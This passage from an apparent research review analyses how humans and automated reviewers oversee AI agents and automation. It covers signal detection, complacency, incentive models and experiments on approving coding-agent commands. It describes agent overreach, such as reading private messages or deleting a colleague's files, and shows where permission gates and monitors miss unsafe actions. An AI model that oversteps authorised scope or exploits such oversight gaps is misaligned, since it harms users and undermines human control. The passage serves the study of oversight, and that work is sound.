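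The drawback is that the searcher picks something every time. An airport screener would pick the most gun-like object in each bag, usually a harmless one, and somebody would still have to decide whether it was a gun. Gillies and Kosovicheva tested this second step in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*. After clicking on the most T-like object, participants said whether it really was a T. They were less likely to accept a real T when Ts were rare.

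The same thing happened with videos of roads. Participants located the hazards about equally well at either prevalence, but when hazards were rare, participants were less likely to say they would need to respond. The new question helped people look in the right place but did not change how much evidence they wanted before saying yes.

A quota might still be useful for choosing which cases to investigate. Suppose a supervisor with a d′ of 2 sends a colleague the most suspicious action from every batch of 100. Over 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, the colleague would receive 100 cases, including about a third of the harmful ones. If the same supervisor instead used the criterion that minimises total mistakes, they would stop fewer than 1% of the harmful actions. The quota requires one selection per batch, so the rarity of harmful actions cannot make the selection stricter.

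The colleague would still have to make a yes-or-no decision on each case, but about three of the 100 would be harmful, a prevalence some 30 times higher than in the original stream. They could also collect more evidence on each case than anyone could when checking all 10,000. But a supervisor cannot wait for a batch of 100 if each action runs after 14 seconds, so this method suits a later review better than a veto.

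### Choosing better searchers

People differ enormously in how well they find rare targets. In an earlier study by Schwark and colleagues, three of 40 participants found none of them and eight found all of them. For *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker gave 141 students about an hour of tests and compared the results with their ability to find a T at a prevalence of 10%. Five measures together explained just over half of the variation in performance:

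- performance in the same search at a prevalence of 50%
- visual working memory, meaning how many coloured squares they could keep in mind
- ability to sustain attention during a dull task
- speed in redirecting attention after a misleading cue
- introversion

The search at 50% prevalence was by far the best predictor. This is convenient for employers because a test with many targets takes minutes, whereas a realistic test with few targets would take thousands of trials. None of the five measures was associated with more false alarms, and students who did well at 50% prevalence or had better working memory made fewer. Better searchers also generally took longer to conclude that no target was present. Selection therefore seems to find people with better sensitivity, not just people who report targets more readily.

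Selecting searchers with these tests could improve performance a lot. At 10% prevalence, the students' hit rate minus their false-alarm rate averaged 40 percentage points. If scores follow a bell curve and the tests predict as well for new applicants, hiring the fifth who test best would raise the average to about 60, slightly more than the unselected students scored when half of the displays contained a target. But tests usually predict less well for new people than for the people they were developed on, and the students searched for nothing more complicated than a T. Selected searchers might also still miss more targets when targets are rare than when they are common.

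### Using more than one person

The evidence on double reading, in which two people examine the same case, is mixed. Reviewers disagree about what Wolfe's team found in 2007. Chen and Howe report that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too, but Kunar and colleagues list the study among those in which double reading helped. In 2021 Kunar and two colleagues found fewer misses when pairs of volunteers read mammograms. Hadjipanayi and colleagues mention that having each person search for a different kind of target also reduced misses.

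The benefit depends partly on how an organisation combines the answers. Suppose two supervisors each catch 40% of harmful actions, and their misses are independent. If either can veto an action alone, together they catch 64%, but they also make nearly twice as many false vetoes as one supervisor would, which is much the same drawback as that of a looser criterion.

A majority vote reduces false vetoes, but it makes misses more common when each voter catches fewer than half of the targets. In the field experiment by Epping and colleagues, feedback on a balanced set of images made people more willing to report abnormal cells. An organisation might avoid the problem by using such feedback to loosen everyone's criterion, then letting a vote remove many of the false alarms. The table uses invented rates to show how this would work for three voters with independent errors.

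| | Each voter: hits | Each voter: false alarms | Majority: hits | Majority: false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict criterion | 40% | 1% | 35% | 0.03% |
| Looser criterion after balanced feedback | 70% | 10% | 78% | 2.8% |

Voting discards information, because a voter who is nearly certain counts the same as one who is guessing. Averaging people's ratings of how suspicious each action looks preserves more of it. In the signal detection model, if n people have the same d′ and the correlation between their errors is r, the average of their ratings has a sensitivity of

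d′ × √[n / (1 + (n − 1)r)]

Three supervisors, each with a d′ of 2 and independent errors, would together have a d′ of about 3.5. At 1% prevalence, with misses and false vetoes equally bad, the ideal catch rate would rise from 10% for one supervisor to 66% for all three. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, their combined d′ would be only about 2.4 and the ideal catch rate 26%.

### Better discrimination or more false alarms?

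The table sorts the remedies for which researchers examined false alarms as well as hits.

| Remedy | Criterion | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts of common targets | Looser | Unchanged in volunteers, better in cytologists and TSA officers |
| Probe trials with letters | Unclear | Probably better for targets that resemble the probes |
| Fake targets among tumour-like discs | Looser | Unchanged |
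| False reports of too many misses | Looser | Unchanged |
| Message about the importance of finding cancers | Looser | No reliable change |
| Signed pledge | No reliable change | Better with letters, unchanged with mammograms |
| Selection by ability | No sign of a looser criterion | Better |

The difference matters a great deal when only one action in a thousand is harmful. With the strict criterion that minimises total mistakes, Supervisor B catches four harmful actions and wrongly vetoes one harmless one. Loosening the criterion alone could bring B back to eight catches, but with 40 false vetoes. To catch eight with only one false veto, B's d′ would have to rise from 3.5 to about 4.6.

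A second, equally able supervisor could provide that improvement if the two averaged their ratings and their errors were independent. Their combined d′ would then be about 4.9, but it would be only about 4.0 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Two people who read the same alert and check the same logs are likely to be misled by the same things, so the second supervisor would add most by checking a different source, for example by phoning the person who runs the server.

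## Checking automation that is almost always right

In most of the search experiments, people looked for targets themselves, whereas a supervisor of automated defence checks a machine that has already searched and has nearly always been right. Psychologists have studied this kind of checking since the 1960s, mainly in flight simulators, and found that people with other work to do usually check a machine less well the more reliable it is. Business-school researchers have since argued that checking less can be a rational response to how employers pay for checking.

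### Rarity, time and trust

People may miss a machine's rare failures because of the low-prevalence effect, the vigilance decrement or automation complacency. The three often occur together, but each can occur alone.

The low-prevalence effect can make a radiologist miss a cancer in the first mammogram of the morning, when she isn't tired and has no software to rely on.

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a monitoring task goes on. A guard might watch a camera feed on which somebody climbs a fence five times an hour, all night. If the guard spots nearly every climber in the first hour but only half in the fourth, rarity cannot explain the decline, because climbers appear equally often in both hours.

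Automation complacency is poor checking of an automated system that has usually been right. Suppose an editor starts the day with two machine-translated pages, each containing ten mistakes. The editor reads the first closely because it comes from an unfamiliar program, but skims the second because its program has been reliable for years. Mistakes are common on both pages and the editor is fresh, so the difference in care is due to trust in the second program.

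A supervisor with a veto could be subject to all three at once, and the three are hard to tell apart in data. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people check a machine less as its failures become rarer, which closely resembles how they detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare.

### Flying while watching the gauges

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty participants flew a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed low or stayed high for some participants, and switched between low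 and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine performed at a steady level caught substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine's performance kept changing. Some of the steady routines performed poorly throughout, so the difference wasn't simply due to some routines being better than others. People may have less reason to keep watching a routine that always behaves the same way.

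When participants had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference. The low-prevalence effect, by contrast, occurs even in people who are only searching. The difference suggests that complacency in this experiment was a way of dividing attention. Steering needed constant corrections, while participants could neglect the gauges for minutes without anything going wrong.

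*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes a similar experiment from the 1990s. Participants who watched for engine malfunctions without automated help detected 70% of them, but those monitoring an automated system detected less than 40%. Pilots detected less than 60%.

However, automating a task does not always make failures harder to notice. In 1977, Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft in zero visibility. The pilots missed some failures in the controls they were operating by hand, but none in those the autopilot was operating. Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found the opposite with a simpler steering task. According to Gawron, one proposed explanation is that manual control helps people notice failures if they can feel that something is wrong and have attention to spare. A person supervising software that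 isolates computers gets no such physical cue.

People may also notice a failure too late. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron describes, some autopilots stopped working during the final approach, while others began a slow drift. Pilots missed 39 of 216 stoppages but only 5 of 216 drifts. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice a stoppage and 7.2 seconds to notice a drift. A supervisor in Microsoft's QNET timeline would have had 14 seconds. Monitoring an autopilot is very different from supervising automated defence, but a harmful isolation that looks like any other gives the supervisor as little sign of trouble as a stopped autopilot gives the pilot.

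### One failure in half an hour

Participants in those experiments encountered several failures, so they had reason to expect more. In Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. One group steered, managed fuel and monitored the engines. Another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

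People who did all three flight tasks were worse at noticing the single automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when there was no automation. More of them noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten, and the same was true of the group with the simple vigilance task. But people who only monitored the engines noticed the failure equally well whether it came early or late.

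Neither time alone nor the machine's clean record can explain this pattern, because the people who only monitored the engines had also spent half an hour at the task and seen the same record. A plausible explanation is that the steering and fuel tasks drew attention away from the engines in one group, while boredom and mind wandering caused the decline in the group with the simple task. Monitoring the engines alone may have been interesting enough to hold people's attention without overloading them.

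If so, a supervisor with no other duties could still monitor poorly. Reading hundreds of nearly identical alerts is probably more like the simple vigilance task than like watching an aircraft's engines.

### Reliability, experience and trust

Everyone in the 1996 experiment faced one failure, so the experiment could not show what happens when a machine becomes more reliable. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) varied reliability in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. They also had to detect a single automation failure over three sessions, a longer wait than in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment.

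People monitored automation far worse when it was about as reliable as real equipment. They also monitored less well as they gained experience with the system, and when the displays were more demanding. Practice with a machine that hardly ever fails mostly teaches people that looking at it is a waste of time, so a new supervisor who does well in the first week might do worse after a year.

People trusted the automation more, and monitored it less well, when it was more reliable. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiments, also found that people who reported more trust in automation were worse monitors overall. This doesn't prove that trust caused the misses, because people who paid less attention would have noticed fewer failures and so had less reason to distrust the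 machine.

The best-supported finding is that people with other work to do miss more failures when a machine is highly reliable. Gawron reports that another experiment by Parasuraman's group found the same pattern. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists complacency under a heavy workload among the obstacles to human oversight of AI, citing a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. It is less clear whether people are generally worse at monitoring a machine than at doing its job themselves, because the pilot studies conflict.

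### What checking is worth to the checker

A person who stops checking may be responding to incentives, although the psychologists describe complacency as a failing. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which an employer has to pay people more to keep checking an AI as it becomes more reliable. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an employer might then reasonably delay adopting better AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures.

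Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a more general one. Their model works as follows:

1. The machine makes an error with probability p.
2. The checker chooses an effort e between 0 (accepting everything) and 1. This effort has a personal cost, c(e).
3. If the machine has made an error, the checker catches it with probability q(e). The final result is therefore right with probability 1 − p + p × q(e).
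4. In the simplest version, the employer pays R for each right result, and the checker chooses the effort that maximises R × [1 − p + p × q(e)] − c(e).

Effort adds only R × p × q(e) to the checker's expected pay, because the rest comes from the machine's work and doesn't depend on the checker's effort. If p falls to a tenth of its value, the amount that any given effort adds also falls to a tenth.

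Suppose the catch rate equals the effort, q(e) = e, and effort e costs the checker e²/2 dollars' worth of time and tedium. Checking an action as thoroughly as possible (e = 1) then costs 50 cents. The best choice of effort is R × p, with R in dollars, up to a maximum of 1.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Catch rate when pay is $5 per right result | Pay per right result needed for a 50% catch rate |
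|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 50% | $5 |
| 1% | 5% | $50 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | $500 |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a checker who does nothing earns $5 on 999 of every 1,000 actions. Perfect checking would raise the checker's expected pay by half a cent per action but take 50 cents' worth of effort. For the checker to stop five of the ten harmful actions in 10,000, the employer would have to pay about $5 million for effort that costs the checker $1,250.

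No employer would do this, and there are cheaper ways to create the same incentive. The employer could pay a salary and deduct $500 for each harmful action that gets through, which would come to only $2,500 if five got through. Yin and colleagues prove that, if pay can never be negative, the cost of any scheme based purely on accuracy still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. But their lower limit on the cost of these more flexible schemes rises slowly. For a checker who is indifferent to risk, it only triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, whereas the pay in the table rises a hundredfold.

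Deductions also depend on finding out about misses, and a security team often won't find out. Yin and colleagues therefore propose that the employer plant errors by making the machine give a wrong answer on a small random share of tasks, and pay a bonus for each planted error the checker corrects. In the example above, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying $10 for each correction would sustain a 50% catch rate at an average cost of 25 cents per task, however rare real errors became. Planted errors resemble the probe trials from the search experiments, but they work by rewarding effort rather than by directing where people look. The checker must be unable to tell them from real errors, and in a security team the software must never carry out a planted action that somebody fails to veto.

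The model leaves out false vetoes, because effort in it can only correct errors. A supervisor facing a $500 deduction for each miss might veto anything doubtful, and the employer would then need to penalise false vetoes too. It also leaves out professional pride and concern for the people a mistake would hurt, which could keep somebody checking without a financial reason to. But effort may fall more abruptly than in the table. In a related model from *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), it falls to zero once the AI's proficiency passes a threshold.

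### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the prediction that better AI makes people work less. The underlying model has a similar threshold, which means a better machine could lead to worse decisions. A person can always get the right answer by checking, but checking takes effort. If that effort offsets a tenth of the value of a right decision, the person checks whenever the machine's advice is more than 10% likely to be wrong. With a machine that is wrong 11% of the time, the person would check everything and always be right. With one that is wrong 9% of the time, the person would check nothing and be right in only 91% of cases.

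Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each screen 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so their true ability was known. Recruiters had either no AI or advice from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI were told roughly how accurate it was. All recruiters earned an hourly wage plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the results below come from the other 32, which recruiters screened without feedback.

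| AI advice | Right decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 72% | 20 |
| Right in 75% of cases | 75% | 30 |
| Right in 85% of cases | 74% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about a third less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. The weaker AI seems to have increased people's effort, rather than the better AI reducing it. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to uncover more information, did not differ reliably.

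The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point score that also took account of their confidence, but that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

The economist Jason Collins doubts that it would replicate. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), he points out that the two descriptions differed in more than the percentage. Recruiters read in the instructions that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates chosen by the better AI but only "pleased" with those chosen by the other, and this wording may have influenced them more than the accuracy did. Collins is more confident about the result for time.

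Collins also notes that the 85%-accurate AI would have done better alone. Recruiters who could overrule it lowered accuracy by about 11 points, because they rejected far more good advice than bad. Even recruiters with the perfect AI, who were told it was right more than 99% of the time, made the wrong decision in about 15% of cases, always by overruling correct advice. More experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI than less experienced ones.

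A supervisor who overruled sound defensive actions as often as the recruiters overruled sound recommendations would make about 1,500 false vetoes in 10,000 actions. Real supervisors would probably veto much less often because, unlike the recruiters, they don't have to decide on every case. Still, the experiment shows that people don't always defer to a machine with an excellent record.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants put in less effort when an AI was confident, but also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Giving people the AI's predictions as well added almost nothing. This policy would not help when an attacker induces a defensive action by staging a convincing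 intrusion, because the software would be confident.

### Nurses and a wrong prediction

The recruiters were advised about candidates whom nobody was going to hire. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes an experiment closer to safety work, in which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested what people do when the machine is badly wrong. 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses remotely monitored simulated patients. Each participant judged ten cases, rating from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would soon need emergency care.

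Every case came with vital signs, laboratory results and other patient data. Depending on the experimental condition, participants also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, the AI's notes on the relevant data, both or neither. Performance improved by 50–60% with more accurate predictions and fell by more than 100% when the prediction was most wrong. These percentages are changes in a score based on the concern ratings, so a fall of more than 100% does not mean that participants misjudged every patient.

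The notes made little difference, even when they contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Ohio State University quotes Rayo as saying it "swept everything else away". Researchers call this automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation against one's better judgement. It differs from complacency because the person may be looking at the evidence. Ten cases are also too few for anyone to have grown careless through long experience with a reliable machine.

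The words "confidence 99%" on an alert could work like the red bar for a supervisor. Adding the evidence underneath might not help if people have already read the number. Gawron describes an experiment from 2000 by Kerstholt and Passenier in which maritime students diagnosed faults with either a fully automated system or one that made them enter readings from the affected equipment. Both systems gave the same advice, but students took more wrong actions with the fully automated one. A security team could similarly require a supervisor to enter findings from the logs before the software reveals its recommendation, although this would take longer than 14 seconds.

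### Rarer failures or greater trust?

The visual search experiments varied how often targets appeared, and gave people no other tasks and no machine to rely on. The automation studies added other tasks, advice from a machine and a reason to save effort. Only some of them varied how often the machine failed.

| Study | What differed between conditions | Did the failure rate differ? |
|---|---|---|
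| Parasuraman and colleagues | Steady or changing reliability; other tasks or none | Yes, but the main comparison is between steady and changing |
| Molloy and Parasuraman | An early or late failure; type of task | No, one failure for everybody |
| Bailey and Scerbo | Reliability, experience and complexity | Yes |
| Dell’Acqua | Accuracy of the AI and how the instructions described it | Yes: 25%, 15% or none |
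| Nursing study | Kind of AI help; how right or wrong each prediction was | Not as a separate condition |

Even where the failure rate did differ, a more reliable machine also deserves more trust, so a rise in misses could come from either the rarity of failures or the added trust. The finding that people caught 70% of engine malfunctions without automation and less than 40% with it has the same weakness. People with automation had to catch only the malfunctions it missed, which were rarer, so the low-prevalence effect could account for part of the gap.

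To separate the effects of a machine's reputation and its failure rate, researchers would need to change only the reputation. Collins suggests a similar test in which the recruiters would use the better AI but read the description written for the worse one. If they then checked the AI more carefully, employers could reduce complacency by describing their software more modestly.

More reliable software is still usually safer, even if people check it less. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful and a supervisor stops 60% of them, so 40 get through. If better software reduces the harmful actions to ten, and the supervisor becomes complacent and stops only 20%, eight get through. But the improvement comes from the software taking fewer harmful actions of its own, so it would not apply to actions that an adversary induces. An attacker who could induce ten harmful actions under either system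 would get four past the more watchful supervisor and eight past the complacent one.

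## What happens when people approve the actions of AI agents

Pilots and recruiters checked machines that did one narrow job. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out whole tasks by editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents ask a person for permission before doing anything risky. Nearly all these requests are harmless, so the person's job is much like a supervisor's with a veto, except that the agent waits for approval.

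### One dangerous command per person

The largest experiment on such approvals comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent for programmers. Its product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes the experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

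Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
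| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or auto mode could stop a command, together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the 89.0% auto mode caught alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so they were least useful on the commands it missed. However, the 5% figure is based on just six refusals.

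Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout.

### How much of this was due to rarity?

Like the covert airport tests, the experiment does not measure the low-prevalence effect, because it had no comparison group that saw dangerous commands often.

The fall from 17% to 5% could equally reflect people learning that the prompts are harmless, vigilance declining over time, or a habit of pressing the same key. It could also come from differences between testers. Each person contributed a single answer, so the early and late figures describe different people, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been people who clicked without reading from the start.

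Even if learned rarity caused the whole decline in refusals, it would explain few of the misses, because most testers would have approved the dangerous command even at the start of their sessions. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate of 17%, about 874 would have approved it instead of 910. The decline therefore accounts for roughly 36 misses, or 4% of the total.

The testers may have already expected harmless prompts when the experiment began. The caption on Anthropic's chart, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, describes them as "paid developers", and developers who had used coding agents before would have approved many safe commands. Their experience that harmful commands are rare could also have lowered the early rate, but we can't check this from the experiment.

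There are simpler explanations. The testers had a coding task to finish, and nobody had told them to look out for dangerous commands, whereas participants in a search experiment know what the target is. They also had little to lose, because deleting everything in a throwaway test environment hurts nobody. A tester could reasonably have approved the command even after recognising it as dangerous, though someone whose own work was at stake might have refused.

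Anthropic's announcement also gives no figure for how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't separate their sensitivity from their criterion. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, their d′ would be about 0.8, and they would be poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused only 0.1%, their d′ would be about 2.0, and most of the misses would be due to a very strict criterion for refusing.

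Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to want human reviewers to look bad. This doesn't cast doubt on the count of 143, but it matters because Anthropic chose the setting, the commands and the comparison. Reviewers probably took less care under these conditions than a programmer would over a live database. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, which are the systems customers rely on.

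### What users approve and reject

Anthropic also reported that customers using Claude Code at work approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic infers that many of them click through by reflex, but the percentage alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one prompt in a hundred deserved refusal.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task, so they are willing to say no. A plan is easier to judge than a shell command, appears less often, and frequently fails to match what the user wanted. The rejection rate may be higher for plans because people say no more readily where faults are common, because they understand plans better, or because plans deserve rejection more often.

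Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A supervisor of automated defence would do the equivalent by letting every veto window expire.

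Anthropic then looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a language model graded the sessions.

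### When overreach is common

People catch far more in some other studies. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, eleven were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven (39%), such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond it, and Yan calls these "overreach".

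Participants used one of three permission designs. Some approved or denied each action individually. Others decided only on actions that a language model passed on to them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers refused. They also blocked about 6% of the necessary actions. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

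Overreach made up more than a third of the actions, but prevalence may not explain this result, because nearly everything else differed too. Yan's participants had no work except supervising. They read plain descriptions of each action instead of shell commands, and had just answered questions about whether an assistant should do similar things without asking. They made 18 decisions in a session of about 11 minutes, too few for much fatigue. The overreach also differed in kind from Anthropic's dangerous commands. One item, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, struck most people as helpful, and 30 of 34 approved it. Participants blocked the other six overreaching actions 68% of the time.

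Yan's data also count against the simple explanation that people approve overreach because it is rare. The designs that filtered out some harmless actions made overreach a larger share of the prompts people saw, yet people approved more of it.

| Design in Yan's study | Share of prompts that were overreach | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---:|---:|
| A person decides every action | 39% | 40% |
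| A model passes some actions to a person | 70% | 46% |
| Standing rules, with "ask" as an option | 52% | 67% |

Prevalence may still have had an effect, because the designs differed in several ways, and participants may have been less careful when a model or their own rules also screened the actions. People with standing rules also saw only the kinds of action for which they had chosen "ask". They chose it for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of their decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Whatever the reason, making overreach more common was not enough to make people block more of it.

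Participants who decided on every action were more reluctant to block actions than someone trying only to minimise mistakes would be. Their average rates imply a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.7. With 39% of actions overreaching, the ideal criterion would be about 0.25 if both kinds of error were equally bad, and participants using it would have blocked about 74% of the overreach. Overreach was too common for rarity to explain their reluctance. They may have thought some of the extra actions were useful, or they may not have cared much because none of the money or messages was real.

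Players of a browser game caught threats at a similar rate, on a much larger scale. They approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some would be malicious. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, written by the game's creator, about 34% of the commands were threats. Across about 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats. While 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands, and 7% approved everything. The creator points out that threats are much rarer in real work. Finding threats was also the whole point of the game, whereas programmers approve commands as part of other work.

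People can also miss most faults when faults are common. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. In two more, the code failed the checks. Although the code was faulty in four of the six tasks and the instructions warned that the checks did not cover everything, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

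Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after receiving a report on their first three solutions, although practice may also have helped. A visible failure also seemed to make them more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of the 11 that came after a correct task in between. These numbers are too small to rely on, but the difference is worth further research.

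At a prevalence of roughly one in three, people caught about 39% of silent defects in code, 60% of overreach and two-thirds of the threats in a game. Rarity doesn't explain these differences, because prevalence was similar in all three cases. They presumably reflect how easy the targets were to recognise and how much attention people paid to finding them. Both factors could also explain much of the gap between these figures and Anthropic's 13.6%.

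Deference to the agent is another possible cause. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which agents were randomly assigned an option to favour, and 50 professional analysts chose their agent's option 86% of the time. The questions had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not a mistake. But people who usually go along with an agent will also approve most of its bad actions, whether those are rare or common.

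### Handing the review to software

If people approve nearly everything, an employer could let software do the reviewing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how its version works. Harmless operations, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. A language model checks the riskier ones in two stages:

1. A quick first check, with instructions to block if in doubt, answers yes or no.
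2. If the first check objects, the model looks at the action again and reasons about it before deciding.

The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve an action. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

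The two stages trade misses against false alarms, much as a person does by shifting their criterion. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the second reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. These results happen to be very close to those of the hypothetical Supervisor B, who stopped 80% of harmful actions and 0.4% of correct ones.

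Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action by hand. The August experiment suggests that few people are that careful, at least with somebody else's code. Willison accepts that constant confirmation makes people careless, but notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

The 89% also applies only to clearly dangerous commands. Whether an action is harmful often depends on what the user has authorised. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated reviewers of three coding agents on tasks with vague instructions. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent tries to delete a colleague's. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating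 what the agent could touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Automated reviewer | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Forbidden actions approved, limits spelled out | Permitted actions blocked, limits spelled out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the three reliably blocked forbidden actions more often than permitted ones. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was close to zero. A stronger model did not consistently help, because for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against them appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human reviewer who didn't know the rule would also have had to guess.

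An automated reviewer can also fail because an action never reaches it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on similarly vague tasks and found that it missed 81% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of the changes agents made were edits to project files, which auto mode did not review. Auto mode also missed 70% of the unsafe actions that it did review.

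Anthropic's software reviewer, which doesn't get bored, blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code, and recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

One compromise is to let software decide most cases and send people only the doubtful ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests pile up, and finds that safety is greatest when the software sends the reviewer only some of the risky actions. The paper did not test this on real reviewers. Yan's second group worked this way. The software sent them ten actions, including all seven that overreached, and people still approved 46% of the overreaching actions.

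### An experiment that would isolate rarity

No experiment has yet varied only how often an agent proposes a harmful action. Anthropic's design would be a good starting point because each person sees one dangerous command, and with enough people, researchers can measure a usable catch rate across the group.

Suppose each participant reviews 1,000 commands, which would take a little over two hours at the pace of Yan's participants. One group sees a single dangerous command, near the end. The other group sees the same command at the same point, but about 100 of its earlier commands are also dangerous. The researchers compare only the answers to that late command. By then, both groups have spent the same time on the task and answered the same number of prompts, so tiredness alone cannot explain a difference between them.

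Several other things would have to stay the same:

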